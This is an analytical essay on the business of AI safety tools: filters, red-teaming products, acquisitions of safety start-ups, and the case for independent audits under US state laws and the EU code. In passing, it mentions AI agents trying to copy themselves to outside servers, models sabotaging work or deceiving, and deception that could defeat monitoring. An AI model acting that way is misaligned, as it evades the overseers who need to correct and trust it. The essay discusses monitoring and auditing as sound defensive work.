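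Computing cost is a reason not to include safety tools in a general-purpose model, though a much weaker one now that probes can do the first screening. Delay is another. In some cases OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user carries on, and intervenes afterwards if the tool finds something unsafe. Intervening late is tolerable for a rude answer, but not when an agent has just sent a payment.

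Wrongful refusals may be the hardest drawback for a developer to accept, because its own customers complain about them. Anthropic's first classifiers made Claude somewhat more likely to refuse harmless questions. The newer system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. At that rate, it would refuse 200 of the bank's 400,000 exchanges. The bank's customers probably ask far fewer questions about pathogens than most users do, so its rate should be lower, and a biology company's should be higher.

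### Companies with several models, or open-weight ones

A developer's classifiers protect only the copies of the model that the developer or its partners run. Suppose the bank uses Claude for customers but runs an open-weight model on its own machines to read loan applications, which it doesn't want to send outside. That model has whatever safety training its makers gave it, but no classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers of open-weight models may follow different safety practices from developers that sell access, since other companies will run and modify the model.

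Independent vendors already face competition from cloud providers for this apparent opening. Like Model Armor, AWS's guardrails work on models hosted elsewhere, including OpenAI's and Google's. OpenAI's moderation service accepts text from any source, but it returns scores alongside an answer only when the answer comes from an OpenAI model. The Defender plan is narrower and covers models on Azure.

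All of these require the bank to send its text to someone else's servers, which is what it wanted to avoid with the loan applications. The bank could instead run gpt-oss-safeguard alongside the open-weight model, or buy software that runs on its own premises. Turbo360 reports that Microsoft sells a version of Content Safety that works without a connection to Azure, for a fixed monthly commitment. The security company Fortinet also sells a gateway that customers host themselves.

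Companies can also use open-source tools, but some no longer receive updates. Among the five open-source guardrails in Agent Security Index, LLM Guard has had no maintainer since July 2026, and Vigil's code has not been updated since January 2024. An old filter still runs, but attackers have had years to find ways past it. A company that depends on one has to do its own maintenance, and a paid product may then be cheaper.

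### Security tools that developers sell

Developers charge separately for some tools built on their general-purpose models. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, sell security products, such as tools that scan a customer's code for flaws.

Security is set to become a major line of business for both companies, according to *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026). On the day OpenAI released its Astra model, it held a separate session on the model's security abilities, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has been pitching security tools to electricity companies. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much they will earn from this. They already have large revenues from coding tools, but some of their biggest customers have become more careful about spending.

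One objection is that these companies would be selling protection against a danger their own models increase, because a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Dotan and colleagues remark that public alarm about AI helps sell defensive tools, even if the companies' warnings are sincere.

Founders who use the tools mostly responded to the complaint about who profits by saying that the tools work. That is a good reason to buy them, but it doesn't address the complaint. Erik Bernhardsson of Modal, which rents out computing for AI, has partly replaced expensive security consultants with the tools. Jean-Denis Greze of the start-up Town said that continuous security monitoring used to cost too much to be worthwhile but no longer does.

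One founder points out that many of the flaws these tools find are in older systems and predate the models. Attackers could therefore look for them with an open-weight model even if Anthropic and OpenAI sold nothing. It also means that sales of the tools could rise sharply while companies fix their old code, then fall. Still, a developer that earns money from defensive tools has less reason to make its next model worse at attack, and a customer may want someone other than the developer to judge whether that model is safe to release.

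Some of this spending seems to be money that used to go to older security companies. Dotan and colleagues cite reporting by The Information that businesses are moving their security budgets from products made by companies such as Cisco and SentinelOne towards AI tools. SentinelOne could therefore lose sales of its older products to the same developers whose models its Prompt Security guardrail helps protect.

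### What is known about buyers

Most published data on buyers covers AI in general rather than safety tools. The figures Nolan cites come from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns a stake in Anthropic and so benefits if Anthropic looks successful. In July 2025, Menlo put Anthropic's share of companies' language model use at 32% and OpenAI's at 25%. That lead is consistent with safety features attracting business customers, but Anthropic also led in coding, by 42% to 21%, which could explain its overall lead by itself.

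Ramp, a provider of company payment cards, found that its customers' AI spending per employee dipped in August 2026. Buyers may therefore be less willing to add a $74,000 plan to a model that already has some protection, but Ramp's figure doesn't separate safety tools from other AI spending.

Customer reviews are even less help. Check Point's listing shows 4.5 stars from 229 reviews, all imported from the review site G2. The most recent ones, from August 2026, are about its product for connecting remote workers to company networks. The reviews on Palo Alto's listing are also about a remote-access product. A bank would have to ask other banks whether they rely on their model developer's safeguards, rent a cloud filter or pay a vendor.

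## What has become of independent safety companies

Customers seldom disclose which AI safety tools they buy, but the companies that sell them are easier to track because investors and acquirers announce their deals. From 2024 to early December 2026, at least 20 of these companies were acquired. Security companies bought 16 of them, and a model developer bought only one, Promptfoo. Some founders had hoped that AI safety would instead become a large industry of its own.

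### The case for safety as a business

Apollo Research tests AI models for signs of deception. It began as a non-profit project and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that some tools can both earn money and reduce the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

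The argument starts from an overlap between what ordinary customers want and what is needed to address severe risks. A bank wants to know whether its agent has sent a customer's details to the wrong address, and a developer may want to know whether an agent has tried to copy itself to an outside server. Both need a monitor that checks every step, flags the few suspicious ones and rarely raises a false alarm, so the bank's money can pay for methods the developer also needs. Hobbhahn considers agent monitoring the clearest example of this overlap, and Apollo has been building tools that monitor coding agents.

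This overlap lasts only if future systems resemble present ones. Hobbhahn expects AI that can automate AI research to be a scaled-up version of today's models. Anyone who thinks safety requires a theoretical breakthrough has little reason to expect a monitor used by a bank to help.

Hobbhahn also thinks the market could be very large. IT security is worth about 5% to 10% of the IT market, and safety tools might take a similar share of AI spending. The bank pays $6,000 a month for its model, so that share would be $300 to $600 a month. Amazon's filters would cost it about $300 and Microsoft's about $600. The market could therefore grow as large as Hobbhahn thinks it could, with most of the revenue still going to cloud providers.

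Safety companies may also raise money more easily than charities, and they could need a lot of it. Programs can already write tests, run attacks and generate examples for training a monitor, and they can do more with more computing power. Hobbhahn estimated that an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027.

If the market for safety tools is as promising as supporters of mission-driven companies say, companies that care only about profit should enter it anyway. The supporters reply that those companies would build what customers notice and would have little reason to look for a rare kind of deception that nobody had complained about. That is plausible, but a company with a mission has to satisfy the same customers, who may not pay for that work either.

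Supporters also compare AI products with card payments. A shop's terminal reads the card, a payment processor passes the request to the card network, and the customer's bank approves it. The shop or the processor may be able to stop some fraud more easily than the bank, even though in a sense all card fraud happens at the bank, which releases the money. A request to an AI product likewise passes through filters, routing software and monitoring tools as well as the model, and any of these could catch a problem.

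The comparison is a good argument for having several checks but a weaker one for having several companies, because Amazon can supply the bank with a model, an input filter and an output filter on one bill. Card payments also have settled rules about who bears the loss from a fraud, so each company in the chain knows roughly how much a better check would save it, whereas companies in the AI supply chain often don't.

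### Objections to safety companies

Some critics worry that safety companies speed up AI development. A good monitor makes an agent more useful, so if unreliability is one of the few things slowing AI down, selling reliability helps developers earn more and train stronger models sooner. Vendors answer that their customers are mostly ordinary businesses, whose extra productivity does little to advance the most capable models, and that developers already employ hundreds of people to improve those models. They also doubt that better safety tools drive the race between developers, which is already well funded and justified on national security grounds.

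That reply is most convincing when the customer would have deployed the agent anyway. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, says companies are deploying AI before they can show that it is secure (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, 2026), though he has an interest in saying so because he sells security products. The reply is much weaker if the bank's board would have forbidden the agent without a monitor, because selling the monitor then makes the deployment possible.

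Critics also expect safety companies to drift from their purpose. Their main example is Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now builds some of the most capable models. Defenders say that one example doesn't establish a pattern, and that Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They add that non-profit researchers can also drift, towards work that pleases grant-makers or gets published, and may take longer to notice because they have no customers who would stop paying.

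Hobbhahn accepts that short-term profit can pull a company away from the problems it set out to solve. Becoming a public benefit corporation offers some protection while the company is independent. But once a security company owns it, the new owner decides whether to keep working on a rare and severe risk or move the engineers to a product that sells better.

A third worry is that developers could build the same tools. Sceptics ask whether a team at a developer that cared about safety only as far as it was profitable would have made the product anyway. If so, the start-up adds little. Supporters reply that profitable gaps can stay open for years. Companies had been taking card payments online since the 1990s, but Stripe's founders didn't set out to make this easy for programmers until 2010. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo supports both sides. OpenAI already had its own evaluation product,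 so Promptfoo had evidently built something OpenAI wanted, but OpenAI could then buy the company.

### Tools with a short life

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that specialised tools that could help prevent human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster can be worth building even if the next general-purpose model makes them obsolete. Much of the work on such tools goes into scaffolding, the prompts and programs that help a model with a particular task. The effort may be worthwhile if the tool works during a critical period or produces something lasting, such as data for training its successor.

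Suppose a monitor costs $3 million to build and brings in $2 million a year after running costs. A year later, a new model does the same job and sales stop, leaving the company with a $1 million loss. If the monitor prevented $10 million of harm to people who weren't customers, society still gained far more than the monitor cost. An investor who expected the new model would not sensibly fund the monitor, but a charity or a government might.

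Forethought also expects the market to develop the most obviously profitable applications soon after they become possible. Outside effort might speed those up by only weeks or months, compared with many months or even years for tools that few people would pay for. An ordinary content filter is therefore a poor candidate for outside effort, since several companies already give one away. By the same reasoning, work that a later model will do cheaply can sometimes wait.

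### OpenAI and Promptfoo

Ian Webster began Promptfoo as a spare-time project while leading a team that built AI features for 200 million users at the chat service Discord. Older security scanners could not detect the failures that worried Webster, such as a chatbot promising a customer something it had no authority to offer. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Promptfoo sends messages to an application as a user or an attacker would. When an attack succeeds, Promptfoo records it, analyses why it worked and tries a refined version.

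Webster and Michael D'Angelo turned Promptfoo into a company in 2024. Investors put in about $23.4 million, including $18.4 million in July 2025, when more than 125,000 developers used the open-source tool and over 30 Fortune 500 companies ran the business version. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* reports that by the time of the sale, 350,000 developers had used the tool, 130,000 of them were active each month, and its users included teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. The company had 23 employees.

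A quarter of the Fortune 500 is 125 companies, four times the number reported eight months earlier. The later count probably includes teams that use only the free tool, so it doesn't show how many of the new customers were paying.

Promptfoo's last valuation is also uncertain. Futurum Group's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises* puts it at $86 million in July 2025, while CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* cites the data company PitchBook's figure of about $119 million. The July investment doesn't fully explain the difference, because adding it to the lower figure gives only about $104 million. OpenAI announced the purchase on 9 March 2026 without disclosing the price.

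OpenAI had launched its Frontier agent platform a month earlier, with early customers including Uber and the insurer State Farm. Frontier agents can work inside a company's customer records and internal systems, where a mistake can do much more harm than a rude chat reply. OpenAI wanted Promptfoo's technology to run tests and to produce records of them that customers could use to meet their compliance obligations.

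Since then, Promptfoo has replaced one of OpenAI's own products. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would shut down Evals, its hosted service for testing prompts and models, on 30 November, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Customers have to recreate their tests by hand and check that the new scoring behaves as they expect. But they can keep Promptfoo tests as files with their own code and run them on their own machines, whereas Evals tests were stored in OpenAI's dashboard. This may make it easier to use the same tests with another supplier's models.

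OpenAI has so far kept its promise to maintain Promptfoo's open-source tool. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) recorded a new release on 25 October and code changes on 9 November. The tool had about 27,000 stars on GitHub, more than any of the nine other open-source tools in the comparison. The open-source edition is free for up to 10,000 probes, or test attacks, a month. On its project page, Promptfoo still invites users to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's and others, though OpenAI now has a conflict of interest.

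Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025, according to RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025). A year later, Protect AI's open-source filter, LLM Guard, lost its maintainer.

### Who bought the others

The table covers companies whose main product tests, filters or monitors AI systems. "Confirmed" means the buyer published the price. The other prices come from press reports or estimates.

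| Announced | Company | Buyer | Kind of buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Security | About $500M |
| 2025 | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Security | $650M |
| 2025 | Apex Security | Tenable | Security | About $105M |
| 2025 | Invariant Labs | Snyk | Security | – |
| August 2025 | Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Security | About $180M, confirmed |
| 2025 | Aim Security | Cato Networks | Security | $300M–350M |
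| 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 | Security | $180M, confirmed |
| September 2025 | Lakera | Check Point | Security | About $300M |
| September 2025 | Pangea | CrowdStrike | Security | $260M |
| November 2025 | SPLX | Zscaler | Security | – |
| 2026 | Acuvity | Proofpoint | Security | – |
| March 2026 | Promptfoo | OpenAI | Model developer | – |
| May 2026 | Deepchecks (team and technology) | Check Point | Security | $10M–20M |
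| August 2026 | Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | Other software | – |
| September 2026 | Guardrails AI | Harvey | Other software | – |
| September 2026 | Aegis | Upwind | Security | About $30M |
| November 2026 | Fiddler AI | CrowdStrike | Security | About $400M |
| November 2026 | Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | Security | About $95M |
| November 2026 | Pillar Security | Vanta | Other software | – |
| December 2026 | Zenity | F5 | Security | About $700M, confirmed |

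Most of the prices up to 2025 come from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and *The AI Agent Security Acquisition Wave* lists the sales of Invariant Labs and Acuvity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) gives the reported prices for Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, and SecurityWeek (2026) gives the reported price for Deepchecks.

The count of sixteen security companies includes Cisco and F5, which also sell networking products. The three other software companies are Harvey; Vanta, which sells compliance software; and Anaconda, which supplies programming tools for data science and AI.

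A few deals fall just outside the table. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to buy Opaque Systems, whose hardware-based technology keeps sensitive data private while an AI system works on it but doesn't check how the AI behaves (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). Counting that deal would raise the model developers' total to two out of 21. Akamai and Palo Alto Networks also bought companies that control how employees use AI or secure the tools agents run on, and counting those deals would increase the security companies' lead.

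Security companies may have that lead partly because they already sell to the departments that worry about AI agents, so they can offer a new tool to thousands of existing customers. Forrester adds that they wanted scarce experts and a quicker route to market, and above all didn't want to be the only large supplier without an AI security product. The start-ups faced customers with tight budgets and governments with differing rules about where data must stay. Developers may have felt less need to buy because they could build their own tools; OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, each released one for finding flaws in code early in 2026.

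An acquired company loses its independence, but customers may still pay separately for its product. Check Point, for example, charges for what used to be Lakera Guard. CrowdStrike plans to turn Fiddler AI into Falcon Observe, a named part of its security platform, and to add Dreadnode's technology to an existing product. Forrester advised customers to ask their suppliers whether they would bundle the new features or charge extra, which suggests that the suppliers had not decided.

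The buyers are also merging. CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to pay $43.9 billion for Zscaler, which owns SPLX. If the deal closes, CrowdStrike will own four of the 20 companies in the table, and F5 and Check Point will own two each. A bank that wants filters from unrelated suppliers will have fewer suppliers to choose from than there are product names.

### The companies still on their own

Among safety tools, red-teaming has the clearest list of companies that are still independent. Agent Security Index compared six commercial red-teaming products in November 2026. Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan were still independent, while the other three suppliers had been acquired or had agreed to be. Enkrypt AI, now part of Anaconda, is the only one of the six suppliers that publishes its prices. It charges $149 or $1,499 a month for its standard paid plans.

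Mindgard's testing tool works with other companies' filters instead of competing with them. In November, Mindgard (2026) announced that the tool can send the weaknesses it finds, with suggested fixes, to a customer's "guardian agents", AI agents that supervise other agents. If a cloud provider includes a free filter, Mindgard can still charge for finding the attacks that the filter misses. The announcement gave no revenue figures and named no customers.

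None of the five companies that Hobbhahn held up as examples is in the table of sales. Besides Apollo and Gray Swan, they are Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools; Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities and sells related security products; and AI Underwriting Company, which writes standards and provides insurance for AI risks. Most of them sell something other than a plain text filter. If a model developer included insurance against its own model's failures in the model's price, customers would be unlikely to regard that insurance as independent.

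These companies are limited evidence. Hobbhahn picked them because they fitted the argument, and a company that is still independent may not have had a good offer yet. Goodfire also needs developers' permission to study closed models. Without revenue figures, nobody outside these companies can tell whether customers or investors are keeping them in business.

### What a sale price measures

Upwind, a cloud security company, bought Aegis nine months after Aegis was founded. Globes' *Upwind acquires Israeli AI security startup Aegis* reported an estimated price of $30 million in shares, although Aegis apparently had no customers or revenue. Upwind put the two founders in charge of a new research laboratory. Upwind was paying for people and technology, so the price doesn't show whether anyone would have bought the product.

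Larger deals can also involve little revenue. When F5 bought CalypsoAI for $180 million, it said it expected no material effect on its own revenue. Zenity, which maps a company's agents and blocks actions that break its rules, is a larger business. Deutscher (2026), in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, reports that F5 expects Zenity to add $20 million to revenue this financial year, which ends in September 2027. If the purchase closes in April, that is about half a year's sales, so the $700 million price is roughly 17 times annual sales of $40 million. F5 also lowered its earnings forecast by 4.1% and doesn't expect its profit margin to grow again until the 2029 financial year, so it is betting on sales that Zenity hasn't made yet.

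A high acquisition price doesn't show that a company's tools work well. LLM Guard, made by Protect AI, missed nearly all the plainly worded harmful requests in the BELLS tests of early 2025, yet Palo Alto Networks reportedly paid $650 million for the company later that year. LLM Guard was only one of Protect AI's products, and Palo Alto Networks may have cared much more about the others.

Reported prices can also be badly wrong. Forrester put the price of Prompt Security at about $250 million, but SentinelOne reported in a regulatory filing that it paid about $180 million. The 13 prices in the table add up to roughly $3.7 billion, and buyers confirmed less than a third of that total.

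According to Kroll's *Cybersecurity Sector Update* (2026), worries about AI lowered the valuations of security companies in the first quarter of 2026. A start-up sold in those months might have fetched a lower price than in the previous autumn, even with the same customers.

Funding is no better as evidence, because investors can make money even if the company never makes a profit. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for a fifth of a safety start-up and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a security company will buy the start-up for $300 million. The investor's share would then be worth $60 million. Even if the share is worthless otherwise, its expected value is $15 million, more than the investor paid. The acquisitions of 2025 would therefore have given investors reason to fund more safety companies, whether or not banks were buying the start-ups' tools.

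Sales after an acquisition are more informative. In August 2026, CTech's *SentinelOne's $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples* reported that SentinelOne's recurring revenue from AI security had tripled, with Prompt Security among the fastest-growing parts. Customers are evidently paying for the tool, though tripling is easier from a small base, and some may have accepted it as part of a larger contract. Stronger evidence would be a bank that kept paying full price for Prompt Security after its cloud provider switched on a free filter.

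## Why some checks must come from outside the developer

The bank's filter protects customers even if nobody outside the bank trusts the company that made it. An audit report is useful only if someone who can't inspect the system, such as a regulator, an insurer or the bank's board, has good reason to believe it. A better general-purpose model can make a better filter, but its developer still has as much reason to hide bad news.

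### Finding flaws and reporting them

Suppose 20 out of 100 new models have a serious flaw. The developers test their own models and find the flaw in 18 of the 20. If they report every flaw they find, the other 82 models get a clean report, and only two of those are flawed. If they report only half, 91 models get a clean report, and 11 of those are flawed.

| Who tests the models | Flaws found | Flaws reported | Models with a clean report | Share of those that are flawed |
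|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that report everything | 18 | 18 | 82 | 2% |
| Developers that report half | 18 | 9 | 91 | 12% |
| Developers with a perfect test that report half | 20 | 10 | 90 | 11% |
| An outsider with a weaker test that reports everything | 14 | 14 | 86 | 7% |

A perfect test would be very valuable to a developer that wants to fix its model, but it would barely help readers of the reports. They learn more from the outsider, even though it misses six flaws, but only if it is honest. If the outsider also hid half of what it found, 14% of the models with a clean report would be flawed, which is worse than with the developers' own testing.

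Developers can withhold bad news without meaning to deceive anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early so it can be released on time. People who work closely together may also stop voicing their doubts.

The same software can be a safety tool in one setting and a check in another. When a bank runs Promptfoo on its own chatbot to find weaknesses, it hardly matters who owns Promptfoo. But if the bank wants to convince an insurer that OpenAI's model is safe, Promptfoo is no longer an outside source, because OpenAI has agreed to buy it.

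### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes an outside check honest comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's air and water, and report to the state regulator. On paper, audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to audit.

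Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They left about half the plants under the old rules and made four changes for the rest:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Plants under the old rules paid about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly $800, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.
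3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues call these back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The old system produced largely false information. For particulate matter from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while back-checks found that 59% were. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

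The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Some firms audited plants under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's own reports across the two systems. The same firms reported more honestly when the plant was no longer their customer, so the improvement didn't come only from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

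Under the old rules, the auditors were already separate companies with their own staff and certificates, but they weren't independent, because the plants chose and paid them.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers made them together. But they argue that the parts depend on one another. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $500,000 in future profit from a client, and has a 50% chance of losing that client if its report is critical. Honesty then costs the auditor $250,000 on average. If back-checks expose one false report in five, and an auditor loses the $500,000 when caught, a false report costs only $100,000 on average, so lying still pays. If a regulator assigns the auditors instead, a critical report no longer costs the auditor future work, and the same back-checks are enough to make honesty the better choice.

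### What carries over to AI

The incentive problem carries over most directly from factory audits to AI audits. An AI auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor that depended on a factory for one.

Back-checks might even be easier for AI than for pollution, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a second team can send the first team's test questions to the same version of a model. But the developer has to keep that version available, and the second team needs the same access as the first.

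Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do much the same work, but AI evaluators often specialise, as Apollo does in deception and SecureBio does in biological risks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised evaluation organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most capable models. A regulator assigning a biology evaluator at random might have only two or three to choose from.

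Gujarat's auditors also had a legal limit to measure against, such as 150 milligrams of particulate matter per cubic metre. No comparable limit is accepted for how much help a model may give someone who wants to make a weapon. An honest auditor can still report what a model did in a test, but readers may disagree about whether the result is acceptable.

Finally, honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten lost its water or electricity supply at least once as a penalty. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and the effect would probably be weaker under an AI regulator that rarely punished anyone.

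### How developers arrange outside testing

Outside testing of frontier models is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reformed one. Brundage and colleagues describe how the testing worked in December 2025. Many of them work for evaluators, including Apollo and METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, so they would gain from more auditing but also know the arrangements at first hand.

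Charities and developers provide most of the funding for these evaluators. Governments fund their own institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute is among the largest, with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Developers take part voluntarily and can influence when a test happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

Most evaluators get the same access as an ordinary customer and can only send the model messages and read its replies. A few see models before release or read confidential documents. Access to a model's parameters or activations is rare. Each developer negotiates its own confidential contracts, and some developers don't name the evaluators they used.

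Paying evaluators from a central fund would solve only part of the problem, because an evaluator that accepts no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to see its next model. The evaluator could lose that access after a harsh report, just as a pollution auditor could lose a client. A rule guaranteeing access might do as much for evaluators' independence as changing who pays them.

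Some recent arrangements for outside review are better than the usual ones. Anthropic asked METR to review its assessment of the risk that two Claude models would sabotage people's work. METR also saw an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could say publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. OpenAI let outsiders criticise drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, and has published excerpts from its testing agreements. British and American government institutes have found problems that developers fixed before release.

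OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. A competitor has the skill and computing power to do this, and doesn't depend on the other company for income. But it may go easy on its rival in the hope of gentle treatment in return, or it may gain from making its rival look bad.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that all twelve policies developers had published include accountability measures, such as internal oversight and outside review. Every policy also provides for its own revision, so a voluntary promise to use outside reviewers gives an evaluator much less security than a law does.

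### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor relies on | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's own statements, plus some tests | Differences between documents and actual practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
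| 2 | Several months | Mostly direct evidence from the areas it samples | Problems outside those areas, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Continuous, over years | Full access to the company's activities | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

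The best current assessments reach level 1. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading developers. They think level 3 is very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible.

A buyer who hears only that a model "passed an audit" could easily misjudge what that means. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding doesn't rule out a capability that takes more skill to bring out, or a second model that the company never mentioned.

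### What the laws require

The economic models of minimum-safety rules assumed that companies comply. Real laws need a way to check whether companies do, and most still rely largely on what developers report about themselves.

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for large developers of frontier models. New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. DLA Piper (2026) found the laws very similar, except that Illinois requires audits. All three require developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report on new models and serious incidents.

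A developer can do nearly all of this with its own staff. Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, the framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and the report on a new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Neither provision requires the developer to hire an outside evaluator, so it could apparently comply by reporting that none were involved.

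Incident reports don't require an outsider either. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Short deadlines give a developer a reason to monitor its systems closely, but it can build the monitoring tools itself.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year from 2028 to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Developers have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests this may begin a new phase of regulation, in which governments ask for outside verification as well as disclosure.

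However, the developer still chooses the auditor. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before its final passage also lets the developer pay the auditor. It forbids either company to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year if it dislikes the result. Gujarat's old system limited how many years in a row a company could use the same auditor, but this version of the bill doesn't.

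The audit is also narrow in scope. The auditor has to determine whether the developer followed the law, including its own framework, and assess its internal controls. The bill doesn't ask the auditor to decide whether the model is safe, so a developer that set lenient thresholds and met them could get a clean report. The law covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so the report wouldn't cover whether the bank's agent pays refunds correctly.

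The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation, such as failing to have an audit, carries a fine of up to $1 million. That is no more than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, and about the price of one level 2 audit. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each. Damage to the developer's reputation might matter more than the fines.

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the code's requirement that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models in addition to the developer's own testing. Unlike the Illinois audit, this outside evaluation covers the model itself.

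According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a developer is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could apply quite often while there are so few evaluators. When a developer does use them, it must give them suitable access, which can include the model's activations and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible.

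Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are on the European Commission's list of signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply by other adequate means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. They may be able to avoid outside testing if they persuade the Commission that their alternative is good enough.

| Rule | Can the developer comply using only its own staff? |
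|---|---|
| Published frameworks in California, New York and Illinois | Yes |
| Incident reports in the same states | Yes |
| Annual audit in Illinois from 2028 | No |
| Model evaluations under the EU code | Usually not, but there are two exceptions |

These rules guarantee some work for outside auditors, but probably not enough to support a large industry. If ten developers each spent $1 million a year on audits, the market would be worth $10 million a year. Check Point reportedly paid at least that much for Deepchecks.

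The bank wouldn't receive a separate bill for the audit, because the developer would pay the auditor and recover the cost through the price of its model, much as it does with built-in safeguards. Audits can therefore be sold as part of the model too, at least from the deployer's point of view, but part of the money still has to go to an outside company.

### Objections to outside checks

Developers can reasonably claim to know their models best. They have the training records and the computing power, and their staff have often worked on a model for months before an outsider sees it. This is a strong argument for having developers do most of the work of finding flaws, but a much weaker one for letting them report on themselves, as the example of the 100 models showed. An outside evaluator that has worked with several developers may also recognise a problem it has seen elsewhere.

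The lack of access is partly the developers' choice. They reasonably worry that an outsider could leak trade secrets or a model's parameters. But Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already let outsiders see sensitive material during mergers and financial audits. Someone auditing an AI model could work on the developer's premises or use a monitored computer, and the Illinois bill lets developers restrict note-taking and copying. Technical protection is less advanced. Anthropic and the UK institute have tested a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's questions, but only on small models that customers don't use.

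Evaluators' access to computing power may be harder to settle. An evaluator can't afford to repeat a developer's largest experiments, so the developer would have to supply the machines. The developer could then see how the evaluator was testing the model, unless the set-up prevented this. The access clause in the Illinois bill covers materials but doesn't mention computing power.

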